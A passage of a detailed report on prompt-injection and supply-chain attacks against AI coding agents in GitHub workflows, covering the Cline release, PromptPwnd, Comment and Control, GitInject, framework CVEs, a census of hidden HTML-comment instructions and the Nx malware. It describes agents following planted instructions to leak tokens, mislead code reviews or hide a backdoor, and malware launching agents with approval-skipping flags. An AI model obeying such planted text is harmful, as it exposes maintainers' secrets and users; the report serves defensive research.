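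StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of the tampered version, which many reports present as the number of people or machines that installed it. Build servers, registry mirrors and security scanners also download packages, and one developer may download the same version several times. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to 17 February, or roughly 4,650 in an average eight hours, so 4,000 is about the package's normal traffic. The count is therefore a poor measure of how many people ended up with OpenClaw. Some certainly did, since Microsoft's security team observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

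Security companies disagree about how much danger those people were in. Likhith describes OpenClaw as a persistent foothold for an attacker, because its background service keeps running after a restart and can execute commands. Plate replies that the added line installed the package but neither set up nor started that service. He compares the attack to a prank and sees no need for affected users to replace their passwords and tokens. Snyk, a business partner of Cline, advises them to replace any credentials on the machine.

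Plate's account of this particular release is better, because software that never starts can't give anyone access. But the attacker could have put any command in that line, including one to copy every token on the machine. The official advisory's "low" severity rating fits the harm that users suffered but doesn't reflect how much control the attacker had.

### Who took the token

Khan demonstrated only the first step of the chain, in which Claude installs the package and the package's script runs. He had successfully used cache poisoning against other projects, but he did not poison Cline's cache or take its tokens. After the tampered release appeared, he added a statement that he had not run overt tests on Cline's own repository.

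Someone other than Khan apparently poisoned the cache used by Cline's nightly workflows. Between 31 January and 3 February, Khan noticed odd failures in those workflows. A routine cleanup step, which normally prints several lines, had failed without printing anything. Khan recognised this as a trace of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had published. The restored cache also seemed to lack the packages it should have contained.

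Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found an earlier trace. Using Raptor, a security tool built on Claude Code, he searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered an issue that had since disappeared from Cline's repository. An account called "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", had opened it on 28 January. Its title closely followed those in Khan's tests. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed several more issues over the next three days.

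The attacker had probably copied the title from Khan, whose test copy of the repository was public. Anyone could have read the issues he opened there from 2 January onwards. Khan has since said that someone else found his proof of concept and used it to attack Cline.

The issue that Bargury recovered dates from 28 January, twelve days before Khan's article, which suggests that the article did not give the attacker the idea. Snyk's summary places the exploitation eight days after the article, on 17 February, but nobody could have attacked the vulnerable workflow then because Cline had deleted it on 9 February. Khan's public test copy may well have helped the attacker, but Cline had already had his private report for almost four weeks by 28 January.

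Nobody has published direct evidence of the theft. The install script in the attacker's package downloaded a second script from a page that no longer exists, and Bargury writes that he could not recover that script. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that the exact method remains unconfirmed. But the planted issue, the silent failures in the nightly workflows a few days later and the working npm token closely fit Khan's chain, and no published account offers another explanation.

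It is less clear whether the same person published version 2.3.0. Bargury's report attributes both the theft and the release to "glthub-actions" with high confidence, but a draft preserved in *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a record of his investigation, lists this as an open question because a third person could have obtained the tokens. Bargury believes the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter, who looks for security flaws in return for rewards. A day before the attack on Cline, it had probed a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such research. The harmless payload also supports his view, but publishing an unauthorised release to real users goes well beyond what is needed to prove a flaw.

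If the theft happened around the end of January, the thief also held working tokens for the VS Code extension for about a week, until Cline revoked them on 9 February. Cline later matched every extension release from the period to an authorised run of its workflows, so the thief doesn't seem to have used the tokens.

### What Cline changed

Cline apologised to Khan for its "unacceptable" response time and acknowledged that he had been right to doubt the token replacement. It removed its AI triage workflows and said that any similar automation in future would have read-only access and no shell. It also stopped using the cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Cline now publishes npm releases only through trusted publishing, which leaves no long-lived npm token to steal. When it replaces a credential, staff must now test that the old one has stopped working. The company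 also promised an outside audit of its build system and a formal process, with deadlines, for handling security reports.

Trusted publishing would have prevented the release on 17 February, because its short-lived credential would have expired before the attacker tried to use it two weeks later. It offers less protection when an attacker's code runs inside the release job. In May 2026, attackers poisoned the build cache of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and took a short-lived publishing credential from the memory of a running job. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). According to Rapid7 (2026), these releases carried TanStack's genuine identity, so a check for trusted publishing would not have flagged them. The attackers got in through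 a workflow that mishandled pull requests from strangers, without using prompt injection. Keeping the cache out of release jobs, as Cline now does, blocks this kind of attack whether or not an AI agent is involved.

Khan had also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate identity, with tokens that can't publish the production release. Cline did not announce this separation in its post-mortem, although it says it is reviewing all its automation credentials. As long as both versions of the extension share a publisher, anyone who obtains a token leaked from the nightly job can still publish to everyone who uses the production version.

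## The same workflow flaw in other projects

On 4 December 2025, Aikido Security, a company that sells code scanners, described the danger of putting strangers' text in the prompt of an agent with powerful tools. Seventeen days later, Cline's maintainers added their triage workflow, which had this flaw. Since Aikido described it, researchers have found the same flaw, or a similar one, in repositories belonging to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and in hundreds of smaller projects.

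### PromptPwnd

Aikido calls the flaw PromptPwnd. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* lists four tools whose workflows can have it: Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent), Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's AI Inference, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply. Daelman reports that the flaw affects at least five Fortune 500 companies but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check that figure. He describes one case in full, that of Google's own repository for Gemini CLI.

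A workflow there used a Gemini model to sort each new issue. It passed the issue's title and body to the prompt through environment variables, which are named values that a program hands to the commands it starts. This is a standard protection against titles that contain shell commands, because the shell treats the title as plain text. It doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the text is still part of the model's prompt.

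The agent could run only four commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. But the job also held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests. Daelman's test issue complained about a broken login button, then added an instruction that looked like part of the project's GEMINI.md instruction file. The model followed it and edited the issue to include the API key and the GitHub token. On a public repository, anyone could have read them. The short list of permitted commands gave little protection because one of them could publish text.

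Aikido ran the test on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

To help others find the flaw, Aikido released rules for Opengrep, a program that searches code for patterns. The rules mainly look for strangers' text placed directly in a prompt. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the rules on 13,392 workflows that use AI tools. The rules raised 1,658 alerts but caught only 73 of the 496 workflows that the researchers had judged exploitable after manual review. The researchers' own scanner had found all 496, so the comparison favours it. They also checked a sample of 400 alerts that Aikido's rules or three other tools had raised but their scanner had not, and found 13 real flaws.

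### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published three attacks under the name "Comment and Control". Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him test agents other than Claude Code. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account, in which the attacker writes a title or comment on GitHub and the agent publishes the stolen credentials there, in another comment or in a commit. A sandbox that allows connections only to trusted addresses doesn't prevent this, because the agent needs GitHub to do its job.

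The first attack was on Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic action (a reusable workflow step) that checks pull requests for security flaws. The action pasted the pull request's title into the prompt, set no limits on Claude's tools and gave Claude's process all the job's secrets. Guan opened a pull request and used its title to tell Claude to list the programs running on the machine and their environment variables. Claude posted the output, including the Anthropic API key and the GitHub token, in a comment as a security finding.

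Guan and his collaborators attacked Google's Gemini CLI action using an issue title followed by several comments. The agent posted its Gemini API key as a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack. It starts work when someone assigns it an issue, so Guan hid his instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display. The person assigning the issue saw only an ordinary request. GitHub had also removed secrets from the agent's shell, scanned commits for tokens and used a firewall to block connections to unknown addresses. But the agent could use its shell to read the secrets from other programs on the machine. It saved the tokens to a file in a different form from the one the scanner looked for, then pushed the file to GitHub, which the firewall allowed.

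Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command he had used and added warnings to the documentation, but said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid him $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then used Copilot's code to show that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, describing the problem as an "architectural limitation" it had already identified.

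Guan points out that blocking one command leaves others that reveal the same data, and recommends a list of permitted tools instead. But Google's triage workflow had such a list and still leaked its secrets. The list has to exclude every tool that can publish text, or the job has to run without valuable secrets.

By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks. The attack on Claude Code Security Review therefore works for outsiders only if maintainers have given those workflows access to secrets, as Guan acknowledges. The attacks through issues work whether or not maintainers have done this.

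### Eleven attacks on live workflows

*GitInject* (2026) introduced software for testing such attacks on GitHub itself. The software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, opens a pull request or issue containing the attack and lets GitHub run the job. It then checks the result, such as whether a token appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository. For attacks that succeed if a code review misses a flaw, a language model assessed the review and the researchers checked its assessment.

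Testing an attack in the real workflow can change the conclusion about whether it works. In one early test, planted error messages made Claude move a project's release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, but when the researchers repeated it from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the job. Simulations can also miss attacks that work. Of 14 attacks that succeeded on GitHub, the benchmark AgentDojo predicted four, and two other benchmarks predicted none. Their simulated machines didn't contain the credentials that a real GitHub job leaves on disk.

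The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which ran Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations. The attack succeeded against at least one model in 15 of them. Credential theft succeeded in 5 of 10 combinations, and misleading a code review in 5 of 6. Four more successes were "denial of wallet" attacks, in which a very long pull request description runs up the owner's bill for the model. Each attack of this kind cost the owner $1.11 on the Claude workflow if the model complied and $0.32 if it refused.

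Leaving aside the billing attacks, six of the nine models in the main comparison followed none of the instructions planted in the text of a pull request or issue. Instruction files were much more effective. To review a proposed change, the workflow downloads it, and the framework loads any CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md file in the change as the project's own guidance. A stranger who submits code can therefore also supply the reviewer's instructions. Seven of the nine models followed both of the planted files they received, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 followed neither.

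One of these pull requests added a security module with a subtle flaw in how it compared secret values. It also added a CLAUDE.md file with a note that a separate team reviewed such comparisons. Claude raised only unrelated points in its review and described the comparisons as handled appropriately. Without the file, Claude reported the flaw. A sandbox can't stop this attack, because the agent doesn't run a harmful command or send out any secrets.

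Two attacks through CLAUDE.md also succeeded in all five runs on both GitLab and Hugging Face, so the problem isn't specific to GitHub. Five runs are too few to establish that a workflow is safe, because an attack that fails in all five could still have a true success rate as high as 43%. The Gemini results are also limited because the researchers changed the trigger in Google's example so that outsiders' pull requests could reach the repository's secrets, an option that Google documents with a security warning.

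They also tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. A one-line setting that stops GitHub's download step from leaving its token on disk reduced successful attacks to six, and the agent still completed all five ordinary review tasks. Combining that setting with tighter tool restrictions and the removal of Markdown files (the format of these instruction files) reduced successful attacks to two, but the agent completed one fewer review task. Refusing to run the agent for outsiders stopped all nine, because every attack in the set came from an outsider. Taking away the agent's power to merge code did not stop any of the attacks from misleading the review, leaking a credential or running up a bill.

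### Flaws in the agent frameworks

Researchers at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex as they ran in the vendors' own repositories. Two of the flaws are listed in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Both were in the frameworks, so even careful maintainers could remain exposed until they updated.

CVE-2026-54316 let an attacker extract data after a successful prompt injection. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), Claude Code's web-fetching tool treated every page on huggingface.co as pre-approved until Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163. Anyone can publish on that site, which counts requests for certain files as downloads. An injected instruction could make the agent request particular files belonging to the attacker, who could then work out a secret from the download counts. The user saw no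 permission prompt, and a workflow's list of permitted tools didn't restrict these requests. An allowlist of network addresses therefore needs to exclude sites where an outsider can observe the agent's requests, even if the agent can't upload anything there.

PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* explains that CVE-2026-12537 let a crafted settings file in the project run commands on the build machine before Gemini CLI's sandbox started. The attack didn't depend on fooling the model. The flaw affected Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1 and its GitHub action before 0.1.22. According to Penligent's description of Google's advisory, unattended jobs no longer load a project's settings and environment files unless they are explicitly trusted. The update also tightened the handling of permitted tools.

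Anthropic's action had a similar problem. Claude Code now waits for the user's approval before starting a project's MCP servers, but the action approved them all automatically, including any added by a stranger's pull request, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751*. Tenable, which reported the flaw in February 2026, adds that a privileged user had to trigger the action, for example by commenting on the pull request. NVD lists the fixed version as 1.0.74 and Tenable lists it as 1.0.78, so 1.0.78 is the safer minimum.

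The Codex attack exploited a workflow that ran the agent twice in the same folder. The first run had no token but could write an AGENTS.md file. The second run had a token and loaded that file as guidance. PointGuard AI notes that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of the Black Hat findings when they came out.

### How unsafe workflows spread

The clearest evidence of copying comes from a template that GitHub offers for new workflows. It had a model summarise each new issue, then pasted the summary into a shell command. A stranger could word an issue so that the model's summary ended the quoted text early, and the shell would run the rest as a command. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026, but the fix didn't change copies already in other projects, so Wang and colleagues still found the old version in 93 workflows.

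Google's example workflow for sorting issues spread in a similar way. It checked which labels the model had chosen but not which issues the model applied them to, so one malicious issue could change the labels on others. More than 100 workflows used this example or a close variant. The close variants probably have a common origin, but this is an inference. Google corrected the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw.

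*GitInject*'s inventory shows that Anthropic also published an issue-triage example that let anyone start its action, which normally runs only for users who can write to the repository. Daelman calls that setting "extremely dangerous" and writes that an attacker who can trigger such a workflow can almost always make it leak a privileged token. But the two attacks that *GitInject* tried on Anthropic's example failed against all three Claude models. Cline's workflow also triaged issues with the same setting, but that doesn't prove that its maintainers copied the example.

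Default settings seem to matter too. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 AI-related actions and found that only 21 let a workflow restrict who can start them. The table below combines two sets of their counts to show, for each action, the share of workflows using it that they judged exploitable.

| Action | Built-in check on who starts it | Workflows using it | Exploitable workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
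| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action | No | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| GitHub AI Inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The two actions with a built-in check have the lowest shares. This is consistent with most maintainers keeping the defaults, but doesn't prove it, because people use these actions for different jobs. AI Inference often handles text from new issues, and the faulty GitHub template accounts for many of its cases. The scanner could also miss workflows in which Claude fetches the issue itself, because it looked for strangers' text that a workflow passes into a prompt. Daelman considers such workflows just as dangerous.

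The 496 exploitable workflows vary in severity. In 419 of them, a later script used the model's reply, and the worst result was sometimes a wrong label or a misleading comment. In 103, the text reached an agent with tools of its own, and some workflows had both problems. Other people had already reported 153 of the cases, but these were still unfixed. Wang and colleagues prioritised 187 of the new ones for disclosure and received 26 replies.

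In January 2026 RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported a way around the built-in check in Claude Code Action. An attacker could pass the check by registering a bot, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. Anthropic fixed the bypass within four days and made further changes through the spring. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the action's own repository ran the same vulnerable workflow. An attacker could have altered the action there and reached every project that downloaded the new version, even if those projects had not copied the workflow. Neither account describes this happening.

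eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* warns that other organisations could inherit the vendors' exposure because the vendors shipped similar default configurations. The published templates and examples support that warning, but they don't show how many projects are exposed. *GitInject* counted about 30,300 workflow files that mention Claude Code Action in September 2026, along with 2,200 for Codex and 1,600 for Gemini CLI. Those totals include safely configured workflows, so they measure how widely people use the actions and not how many projects an attacker could enter.

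### An unsafe workflow and a safer one

Suppose a project wants an agent to label new issues. The table compares a workflow that has the flaws described above with one that limits what a stranger can do.

| | Unsafe workflow | Safer workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone who opens an issue | A maintainer, after reading the issue's source text |
| What the agent can do | Run shell commands, edit files and post comments | Read the issue and return a label |
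| What the job holds | A token that can change the repository, plus publishing or cloud secrets | A read-only token and the key for the model |
| Whose instruction files it loads | Any in the folder, including a stranger's | Only those on the project's main branch |
| What happens to the reply | A script pastes it into a shell command | A separate job accepts it only if it matches a fixed list of labels, and applies it only to the original issue |

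In the safer version, an injected instruction can still produce the wrong label, which a maintainer can easily correct. The separate job needs permission to change labels, but it never passes the stranger's text to a model or a shell.

Requiring a maintainer to start the job removes some of the convenience that made the agent attractive. It also gives only limited protection, because approval doesn't remove malicious instructions from the text. The person who assigned Guan's issue to Copilot had looked at it, but GitHub's normal view hid the instructions. The limits on tools and secrets must therefore apply even when a maintainer has approved the run.

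Wang and colleagues also suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. The model then receives a stranger's words as tool output instead of as part of the maintainers' instructions. But it still reads them, and Daelman found that Claude Code workflows open to everyone could leak tokens even when Claude had fetched the text itself.

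## A count of hidden instructions on GitHub

Demonstrations show what an attacker could do to a coding agent, but not how often people try. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) of the security company Radware searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that an agent receives but a person looking at the page doesn't see. They reported in November that they had found 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI agents, of which 43 were attacks.

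### How text can hide from people

In July 2026, someone opened issue 28575 in Gemini CLI's repository. The web page shows an ordinary report that the program crashes when an API key contains special characters. The raw text also includes an HTML comment that the page doesn't display. Most agents receive the raw text, so they read the comment too.

The attacker addressed the comment to the agent that looks for duplicate issues in that repository, claimed that the agent was in a special maintenance mode, and told it to run a shell command. The command would have copied the job's GitHub token into a variable whose name resembled the agent's normal output. Any later step that printed or posted the variable would have leaked the token in a form that GitHub's log filter would not recognise. The comment named the agent's real shell tool, so the attacker had evidently read the project's workflow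 first.

People can also hide text in invisible Unicode characters, in formulas coloured to match the background, or in page elements styled not to appear. GitHub removes that styling, but some package registries and editors keep it when displaying the same file. Many published demonstrations use invisible Unicode, but Nakibly and Babo found little use of it. They also scanned the README files (introductory pages) of the two million most-starred repositories and found hidden text for AI agents in 107 of them. In 105 of those files, the text was in an ordinary HTML comment, which doesn't stand out because such comments have many legitimate uses.

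### Finding the hidden text

About two thirds of the issues, pull requests and comments came from a crawl of every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, which supplied the comments and extended the study back to August 2025. The archive is now very incomplete. In August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the crawl, so the study missed most comments.

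Nakibly and Babo first tested a keyword search. They matched 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection against a month of GitHub text and removed the output of AI review tools and anything by repository owners. Of the 123 candidates left, 116 were false positives. In 53 cases the phrase was ordinary English, such as "new instructions". Another 29 were vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted an attack, and 12 were tests of filters. A keyword search also misses attacks phrased in other words or written in another language.

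They therefore searched for hidden text instead of particular wording. Their program extracted HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments, and discarded the standard markers that well-known bots leave. They then screened the rest with two language models, first a fast one instructed to flag anything doubtful and then a stronger one given more context.

| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
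| Items with hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by the first model | 34,448 |
| Kept by the second model | 13,141 |
| Left after the template check | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 2,281 |

Many projects give contributors a template to fill in, with guidance in HTML comments, and GitHub copies the whole template into each new issue or pull request. A scanner then treats the guidance as text that the contributor hid. To exclude such text, Nakibly and Babo compared each hidden passage with every version of the project's templates since August 2025. This check removed 7,890 of the 13,141 items the models had kept (60%), because all the hidden text in them came from a template. Without it, a single line in a popular project's template would have counted once for every contributor who used it.

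The researchers then reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand. The second model had labelled 1,019 of them as attacks, but only 32 were. It had put another 11 real attacks in a different category. An automatic count would have overstated the number of attacks more than twentyfold while missing a quarter of the real ones. A second reviewer labelled a sample of 243 items without seeing the first labels, but the paper doesn't report how often the two agreed. Manual review also can't recover attacks that the models had discarded.

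### Four uses, one of them hostile

The same instruction can be harmless or hostile depending on who wrote it. A project can configure its own agent to skip a check, but an outsider who tells that agent to skip it is attacking the project. Nakibly and Babo therefore counted text as an attack if it was written to make someone else's agent act against that person's or project's interests.

| Use | Items | Example |
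|---|---|---|
| Projects directing their own agents | 1,519 (67%) | An agent claims a task so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A request for Copilot to write its reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 (15%) | An order not to edit the section a person must fill in |
| Attacks | 43 (2%) | An order to send the job's tokens to an outside server |

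Some of the harmless text shows that agents do act on hidden instructions. The software project Fleet asks any agent that fills in its template to add its name and model, and the agent did so in the pull request that the researchers examined. About 11% of the steering items were plans written for an agent and deliberately hidden from human reviewers. These plans aren't attacks, but they mean that the person and the agent checking a change read different documents.

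The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. That average is a poor guide to the risk for a project with a public agent, because attackers choose their targets. Gemini CLI's repository received four attacks and Codex's received two. In 24 cases (56%), the text addressed an agent that the project's maintainers used to sort issues, review code or run build jobs. Nineteen attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and nine named the agent's tools or output fields.

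One account has a large effect on these shares. It posted eleven identical issues in its own repositories, telling any agent that worked on them to star all of the account's projects, follow it and copy the repository. Without those eleven issues, three quarters of the attacks addressed a maintainer's agent.

Stealing secrets was the most common goal, with 19 attacks. Another 16, including the eleven identical issues, tried to get an agent to do an extra task. One targeted a small Discord game that forwarded players' feature requests to GitHub, where the owner's coding agent implemented them. A player requested a new command and added hidden text asking the agent to make the command give that player a million points whenever anyone used it, and to keep this secret during review. The remaining eight attacks tried to manipulate an agent's verdict. In a Microsoft repository, an attacker left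 a fake note telling the triage agent that someone had already reviewed the issue and that the agent must let it through.

Some of the attackers may be security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Nakibly and Babo still counted these six because such services can receive real tokens, but they excluded 11 clearly labelled, harmless tests. Few of the attackers used new accounts. For the 35 attacks where the attacker's account still exists, the median account age was 2.8 years at the time of the attack.

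Most of the attacks were also still online on 10 November 2026, with the hidden text intact in 34 of the 43. The account that posted the eleven identical issues had deleted seven of them, and only one of the attacked projects had removed an attack. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so agents can still read it.

The count covers only hidden text and excludes code, commit messages and instruction files. It would have missed the attack on Cline, because those instructions were in an issue title that anyone could read. The true number of attacks is therefore higher, but the study gives no basis for estimating by how much.

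The overall rate on GitHub was 16 findings per million items. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate on the open web, about 13 per million pages. But the web study relied on keywords, and most of the GitHub findings are projects' messages to their own agents, so the similarity is weak evidence about danger. When Google scanned an archive of the public web, it found mostly simple experiments and pranks, although malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. On GitHub, attacks showed no clear trend, with 15 in June, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September.

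### Markers that outsiders can forge

Nakibly and Babo had not expected to find projects directing their own agents through hidden comments, and they added the category during the review. In a project called aidevops, several agents share a list of issues. An agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again, and the agent that posted the first claim gets the task. In another project, a script reads a hidden marker to decide which Copilot agent should take an issue.

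Owners, members and other insiders wrote 94% of these markers. Their rate rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 in September, and the number of projects in the crawl that used them rose from 11 to 69. But five projects account for more than half of the markers, and the typical project that uses them is tiny, with a single star.

A marker is plain text in a public thread, so outsiders can find its format in the raw text, and anyone who can comment can post a copy. If the agent or script checks only the format, a stranger's copy works as well as the original. A forged claim on a task might only keep agents away from it, but some markers carry more authority. The researchers found 47 markers, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check.

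These 47 are only possible weaknesses, because Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the projects' software checks who posted a marker. They also saw no attack that copied a project's real marker. The fake note in Microsoft's repository came closest, but its author had made up the format.

GitHub records the account behind every comment, so a project can accept markers only from its own bots and maintainers. The script or agent framework has to check GitHub's record, because a forger can write any name inside the marker. For approvals, Nakibly and Babo recommend a visible label or status that only maintainers can set.

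### Replaying the attacks

To see whether the 43 attacks could work, the researchers gave each one to five models offline. Each model played the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, with four simulated tools, including a shell. The researchers recorded what the model tried to do but executed none of it.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out a planted instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model, followed 8 of the 43 (19%), one of them only in part. It followed 4 of the 8 meant to forge a verdict and 4 of the 19 meant to steal secrets. Applying labels is a triage agent's normal work, which may be why Luna more often followed instructions to apply the wrong one. Maintainers are also likely to choose a model like Luna for a job that runs on every new issue, because it is cheap and fast.

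Opus returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet returned none to 16. This blocked the attack but left the real task undone.

The replay differs from a live attack in several ways. Each model gave one response to each item, so the researchers could judge only the first step of a longer attack. They wrote their own short prompts instead of using the projects' real ones. The replay didn't include the permissions and triggers that *GitInject* tested in live workflows. The attackers hadn't written their text for these five models, so the 19% isn't comparable to laboratory success rates of up to 84%.

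At least one attack has worked on a live agent. Microsoft (2026) reported that, in a copy of a large documentation project, a GitHub issue led a triage bot to propose a change containing malicious code. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which texts worked.

The researchers also ran all 43 items with the HTML comments removed, and no model carried out an attack. This was almost guaranteed, because every attack in the set was inside an HTML comment. The result shows that removing comments removes the attacks hidden in them, but not how well this filter would work against an attacker who knew about it.

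GitHub says it removes HTML comments before text reaches its Copilot cloud agent. But Guan's 2026 attack on Copilot successfully used an HTML comment, so the filter may not have covered every path to the agent. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) demonstrates an attack that got past the filter by hiding text elsewhere in an issue.

Removing every hidden comment would also disable the markers that projects use to direct their own agents. Nakibly and Babo suggest removing hidden text only when an outsider wrote it. An agent that sorts bug reports would still have to read the outsider's visible text, which can contain instructions too.

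## The Nx compromise: malware that gave orders to installed agents

Malware already running on a developer's computer can start the coding agents installed there and write their prompts, so it doesn't need to hide instructions in a bug report. An attacker used this method on 26 August 2025 by publishing malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building and testing large JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Nx has 4 million weekly downloads according to Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, and about 6 million weekly installs according to Nx's own post-mortem, by Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*. Researchers call the attack s1ngularity, after the names of the repositories where the malware published the data it stole.

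### A pull request title that ran as code

The attacker first needed the token that Nx used to publish on npm. On 21 August, Nx's team merged a workflow that checked whether each pull request's title followed the project's format. The workflow pasted the title into a shell script and ran the script, so a shell command in the title would run too. Cline's triage workflow later had a similar flaw, since it pasted strangers' titles into a model's prompt. Nx's workflow used no model, and the standard protection, passing the title through an environment variable, would have prevented the attack.

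The job that checked titles had no access to the npm token, but it had a GitHub token with broad permissions. Its trigger, `pull_request_target`, runs a job with the main project's permissions even when a stranger opens the pull request. The repository still had GitHub's original default, which lets workflow tokens write to the repository. GitHub made the default read-only for new repositories in February 2023 but didn't change existing ones.

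OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces Nx's advisory, which gives a timeline in US Eastern time. About six hours after the merge, someone warned on X that the workflow was open to injection. The team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow from the main branch within half an hour. But `pull_request_target` runs the copy of the workflow on whichever branch the pull request proposes to change, and older branches still had the flawed copy. The team also turned on CodeQL, GitHub's code scanner, which reported no critical problems, but by then the flawed file had been gone from the main branch for seven minutes.

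On 24 August, the attacker opened a pull request, which Nx believes targeted one of the outdated branches. The command in its title used the job's GitHub token to start Nx's publishing workflow on code that the attacker had altered. Nx had set up that workflow so that maintainers could start it by hand, which also let programs start it through GitHub's API. The altered code sent the npm token to an outside address. Protections on the main branch blocked direct changes to it but didn't protect the token, because Nx had stored it where a workflow on any branch could use it.

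*GitHub Actions learnings from the recent nx hack* (Houwing, 2025) lists settings that could have interrupted this attack. A read-only GitHub token couldn't have started the publishing workflow. Nx could also have required a maintainer's approval before outsiders' pull requests started any workflow, or restricted the npm token to certain branches. GitHub offered all of these settings, but Nx's maintainers would have had to turn them on.

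Nx has since adopted trusted publishing and now requires a person to confirm each release with a second factor. After Nx added this requirement, GitHub Security Lab found two branches that still contained the flawed workflow.

### Did AI write the workflow?

Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* (2025) states that the flawed contribution "is estimated to have been generated by Claude Code". This estimate is probably based on a label Houwing reports, which reads "Generated with Claude Code". Neither Nx's post-mortem nor its advisory mentions that AI was used to write the workflow.

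The label is good evidence that the developer used Claude Code for the contribution. It doesn't show whether the model or the developer chose the dangerous trigger, or what the developer had asked for. The mistake was familiar. GitHub's documentation warns about this trigger, and in December 2024 attackers had used an injection flaw in a workflow to compromise the Python package Ultralytics. Strumpflohner writes that every pull request to Nx needs approval from at least one of the code's owners, so human review missed the problem too.

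### What the install script did

The malicious packages contained an install script, which stopped immediately on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it used only ordinary code to copy the environment variables, get the stored token from GitHub's command-line program and read npm's settings file, which often contains a publishing token.

The script then looked for the coding agents Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q, and started each one it found with a flag that switches off approval prompts. For Claude Code, the flag was `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns on bypassPermissions mode. Gemini's was `--yolo` and Amazon Q's was `--trust-all-tools`.

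The prompt instructed the agent to search the computer for kinds of files that often hold secrets and write their locations to a text file. The install script then opened every file on the list and added its contents to the stolen data. The agent therefore received only a request to find and list files, without the code that would use the results.

The script then used the stolen GitHub token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded everything there, in an encoding that anyone could reverse. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that the attacker chose this method to avoid setting up a server. The public repositories also let anyone else who found them take the secrets. Finally, the script sabotaged the victim's machine by adding a shutdown command to the files that run whenever the user opens a terminal.

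Training a model to give outside text less weight than the user's request doesn't help much against the Nx malware, because the malware started a new session and submitted its own instructions as the user's request. The model had no reliable way to tell the script from the developer, so it could only judge whether the request looked harmful.

The malware itself supplied the flags that skip permissions, so even a developer who normally approved every command could be exposed. Snyk advises developers not to use such flags, and following that advice may still have protected some Claude Code users. Wiz found that Claude Code sometimes required approval of the flag itself, which stopped the malware's request. Developers who had already accepted the flag for their own use probably lost that protection.

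### What the attacker gained from using agents

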